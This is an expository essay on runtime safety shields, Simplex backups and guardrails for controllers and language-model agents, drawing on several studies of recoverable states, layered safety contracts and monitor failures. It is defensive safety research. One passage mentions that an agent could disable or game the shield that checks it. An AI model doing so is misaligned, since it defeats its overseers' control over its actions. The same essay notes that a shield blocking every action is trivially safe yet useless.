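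In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses sorting to explain how a backup works. A fast, unverified program sorts a list under a time limit. It may rearrange the items but not change or delete them, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

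A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether "keep speed" is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits in which the secondary controller is stable.

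Finding those limits is the difficult part. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, do it with a mathematical proof that the system can't cross a given boundary while the backup is in control. For an environment with finitely many states, a program can search for the recoverable states itself. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a method that amounts to this:

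1. The designer writes down the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment, which has to allow for everything the real environment might do.
2. The program starts with every state that isn't unsafe. It removes each state in which every available action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the set W.
3. For each state s in W, the program lists the safe actions: Safe(s) = the actions in Act(s) whose every possible next state is in W.
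4. During operation, the shield passes a proposed action if it is in Safe(s) and otherwise executes a replacement from Safe(s).

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet close to overflowing.

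In the proof, the system starts in W, every executed action leads to another state in W, and every state in W has at least one safe action, so the system never leaves W. The proof doesn't depend on the model's failure rate, e. The shield therefore reduces h, introduced earlier as the chance that a default action does harm, to zero.

The safety boundary can differ between Simplex and shielding. W contains every state from which some strategy stays safe, while a Simplex system has to switch while its own backup can still keep it safe. At 30 metres, it is too late for a backup that only brakes, but it might not be for one that also steers.

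### The default needs the same check

The shield should come after the default action, in the order model, parser, retries, default action, shield, environment. If it sits between the parser and the default action instead, it has no action to check when the parser returns ⊥ in the third failed cycle, and the default "keep speed" reaches the car unchecked.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses one. For a language model, the list could serve as a mask on the output, and the default action must then come from the list too. The list can go out of date while the model is answering. If the software computes it at 50 metres and the model takes half a second to answer, the car is at 40 metres when "keep speed" arrives, and the command is no longer safe. A final check just before execution catches this.

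In the running example, with three units of fuel and RIGHT as the default, the taxi always runs out of fuel after the model fails at position 1. A shield that only forbids an empty tank allows RIGHT, because the taxi could then stay at (2, 1) forever. When the model next outputs LEFT, which would empty the tank at position 1, the shield substitutes STAY. The shield reduces the probability of running out of fuel from 1 to 0, but the taxi never arrives.

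It is better to count a state as recoverable only if the taxi has enough fuel to reach the station. The shield then blocks RIGHT at (1, 2), which leaves LEFT and STAY. Alshiekh and colleagues replace a blocked action with an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one. If that action is STAY, the taxi can get stuck again, so the designer still has to choose the replacement carefully. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the controller rank several actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. This follows the model's preferences more closely, but it doesn't help with malformed outputs, which contain no ranking.

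A shield also makes verification easier, because a model checker can consider every action in Safe(s) in each state s without running the language model. If the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0 across all these choices, that result holds for any language model, parser and default action placed before the shield.

### When every action is risky

Frozen Lake shows how strict the guarantee is. Cell 6 lies between two holes, and the agent can slip into one of them whichever direction it chooses, so the algorithm removes that cell. It then removes cell 10, where every direction can lead to cell 6 or to the hole at 11. In the end only the top row and the goal remain, with no safe path between them. The only safe action in the top row is UP, so the shield would keep any agent there forever. Mistral's model also stayed in the top row in the verification experiments, without a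 shield.

A designer can tolerate some risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates a PRISM model of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. The user can set the shield's threshold, and any value above zero gives a probability of safety instead of certainty. In one test world the agent must cross slippery ground near lava, and in another it must escape an opponent, which the tool assumes will make the worst possible moves for the agent.

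### Shields for language-model agents

In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model only proposes actions, and symbolic software checks them against constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and the required order of steps. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded in 80.1 per cent and never violated a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded in only 15.4 per cent. When language models did the checking, performance fell by 41 per cent, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors.

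The count of zero violations is expected if the checker is correct, so it mainly tests the implementation. It covers only the written constraints, so a harmful action that breaks none of them would count as safe.

Smaller studies also support simple checks. In the *VReAct* pilot (Afoud and Wu, 2026), fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections without extra use of the model. *SAGE* (2026) checks each step of a household robot's plan before execution and repairs faulty ones, such as putting an object into a closed container. This raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other structure. The gains for more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant, since there were fewer errors to catch.

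Rules are harder to write when the agent sees the world only as text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a guardrail to learn which states are recoverable. They object to guardrails that only block actions, because a car moving at high speed can crash if it refuses to steer.

Their method starts with a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which drops below zero in a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent tries its best to stay safe:

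V(state) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

The state is recoverable if V is at least 0. The guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters that learns a similar value for each action by trial and error in a simulator. If the agent's action has a positive value, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise ReGuard executes the action with the highest value, so it uses the same values to detect unsafe actions and to choose backups.

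They first let each guardrail drive a simulated car on its own. The "privileged" version knew the true state instead of reading a description.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged version | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the larger general models, which are now old, but with a failure rate of 18.8 per cent it cannot guarantee safety. It also erred towards letting unsafe actions through, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own backup failed to keep the car safe.

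A comparison guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger had the lowest failure rate. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, since a real car can't stop instantly, and the cars it guarded reached their goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash at once, and a monitor must detect danger while its backup can still prevent the crash. In the braking example, such a monitor would allow "keep speed" at 40, 30 and 20 metres and reject it only at 10, although the car needs 33.3 metres to stop.

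A guardrail is also much less effective when it can only give advice. In a test with a simulated human driver, ReGuard's warnings cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who obeyed only urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's proof is about a model of the world, and the real car can differ from it in several ways.

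**The environment model.** On a wet road, the car's braking deceleration might be 4 instead of 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. A shield that still uses 6 allows "keep speed" at 50 metres from the obstacle and brakes at 40, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical faults can make Simplex fail in the same way, because its backup controller was designed for how the machine behaved before the fault.

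Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is designed to work only where the environment model is right. If the environment does something the model rules out, the synthesis algorithm counts the safety game as won and permits every action from then on. For example, the model might predict a speed of 17 metres per second after half a second of braking, while the speedometer shows 18. Designers should make the software raise an alarm when it detects such a mismatch.

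If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, a car 40 metres away appears to be 45 metres away, and the shield allows "keep speed". The shield should subtract the largest possible sensor error from the measured distance before comparing it with the threshold.

A backup controller has to work from the car's current state. It can pull over only if there is a hard shoulder, and it can steer around an obstacle only if there is an empty lane.

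If a language model takes four seconds to answer, the car travels 80 metres in that time, 20 metres more than it has available. The shield therefore needs its own clock and must treat a missing answer as an invalid output.

Sha adds protection to this list, meaning that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one. An agent that can edit files on the computer running its shield might disable the shield. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies checks made before an agent acts and assumes the agent makes mistakes but isn't malicious. It says that an agent able to game the check needs a sandbox.

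Assumptions rarely hold with certainty. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose handling this with contracts. Each contract states a property that a component guarantees, the assumption under which it does so, and the probability that the property holds. In their example, a care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

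- The user layer checks the plan against instructions, permissions and policy before the robot looks at the world.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot may act in present conditions. It blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer checks movements and forces continuously, and holds the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can replace all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A braking shield belongs to the functional layer and can't detect whether the car is driving to the wrong hospital.

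If the layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the probability that all three hold is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77,

even if their failures are related. With estimates of how well each layer works once the earlier ones have succeeded, the figure becomes 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. These inputs are illustrative, and they don't fit together. Another formula in the paper, also described as exact, gives 0.826 for the same quantity. A further "lower bound" comes out at 0.830, above that exact value, because it leaves out the cases in which all three layers fail together. The 0.77 is sound if the three probabilities are, but estimating those from an agent's runs is difficult because each step depends on earlier ones.

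By the same arithmetic, if each of the four assumptions above fails on at most one in a thousand of the car's trips, the shield's guarantee fails on at most four in a thousand.

### The cost in finished tasks

If a system can safely wait, a shield can keep it safe by blocking every action. Bensalem and colleagues concede that their contracts don't rule out such a shield, so safety results should be reported together with task success. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports that its household planner took no hazardous actions and had the best task completion among the systems compared. It also defines measures of how often the planner rejects a safe task and how long each check takes.

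*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tests a gate for agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date. At its main setting, the gate let the agent proceed in only 44.17 per cent of cases, with no measured harm at the gate, and 73.91 per cent of tasks succeeded. But 7.03 per cent of cases ended in harm, so the absence of measured harm at the gate doesn't mean the whole system is safe.

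### Tasks with no agreed safe state

Many software and web tasks have no state that everyone would call safe, and without one a designer can't compute which states are recoverable. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but it is less clear what an agent should do if it has paid for a flight and can't book the hotel. Stopping leaves the customer with half a trip, and cancelling may cost money.

Some of these tasks have more structure than they seem to. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, an agent has to get a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout and can remove at most five items. Doing nothing means a bill of $469.89. A state is recoverable if the total, minus the dearest items that the agent can still remove, is at most 50 dollars. An unguarded Llama model made these choices:

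| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made the task fail by 99 cents, with two removals still to go. A shield with this rule would have blocked that removal, just as the car's shield blocks "keep speed" at 40 metres. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight carts tested, so a capable model may not need much help with easy constraints.

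For other tasks, refusing the action is enough. If there is a spending limit and only the agent spends money, blocking a payment keeps spending within the limit. *Look Before You Leap* calls a blocked action a clean failure, because the agent receives an error and can try again. The dangerous case is a silent failure, when an action takes effect but does something other than intended.

Unlike a road, software can often also be copied. *LEAP* (2026) runs proposed actions in a copy of the environment and adopts the result only if the main model chooses the same actions. Its purpose is speed, but a safety checker could inspect the copy in the same way. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) argued that designers of internet servers should accept failures as inevitable and concentrate on recovery and repair. For an agent, this means backups, undo functions and reversible actions.

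Copies and repairs can undo harm only to things the operator controls. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall an email that a stranger has read. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before they are executed. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, someone has to decide on a rule before software can enforce it.
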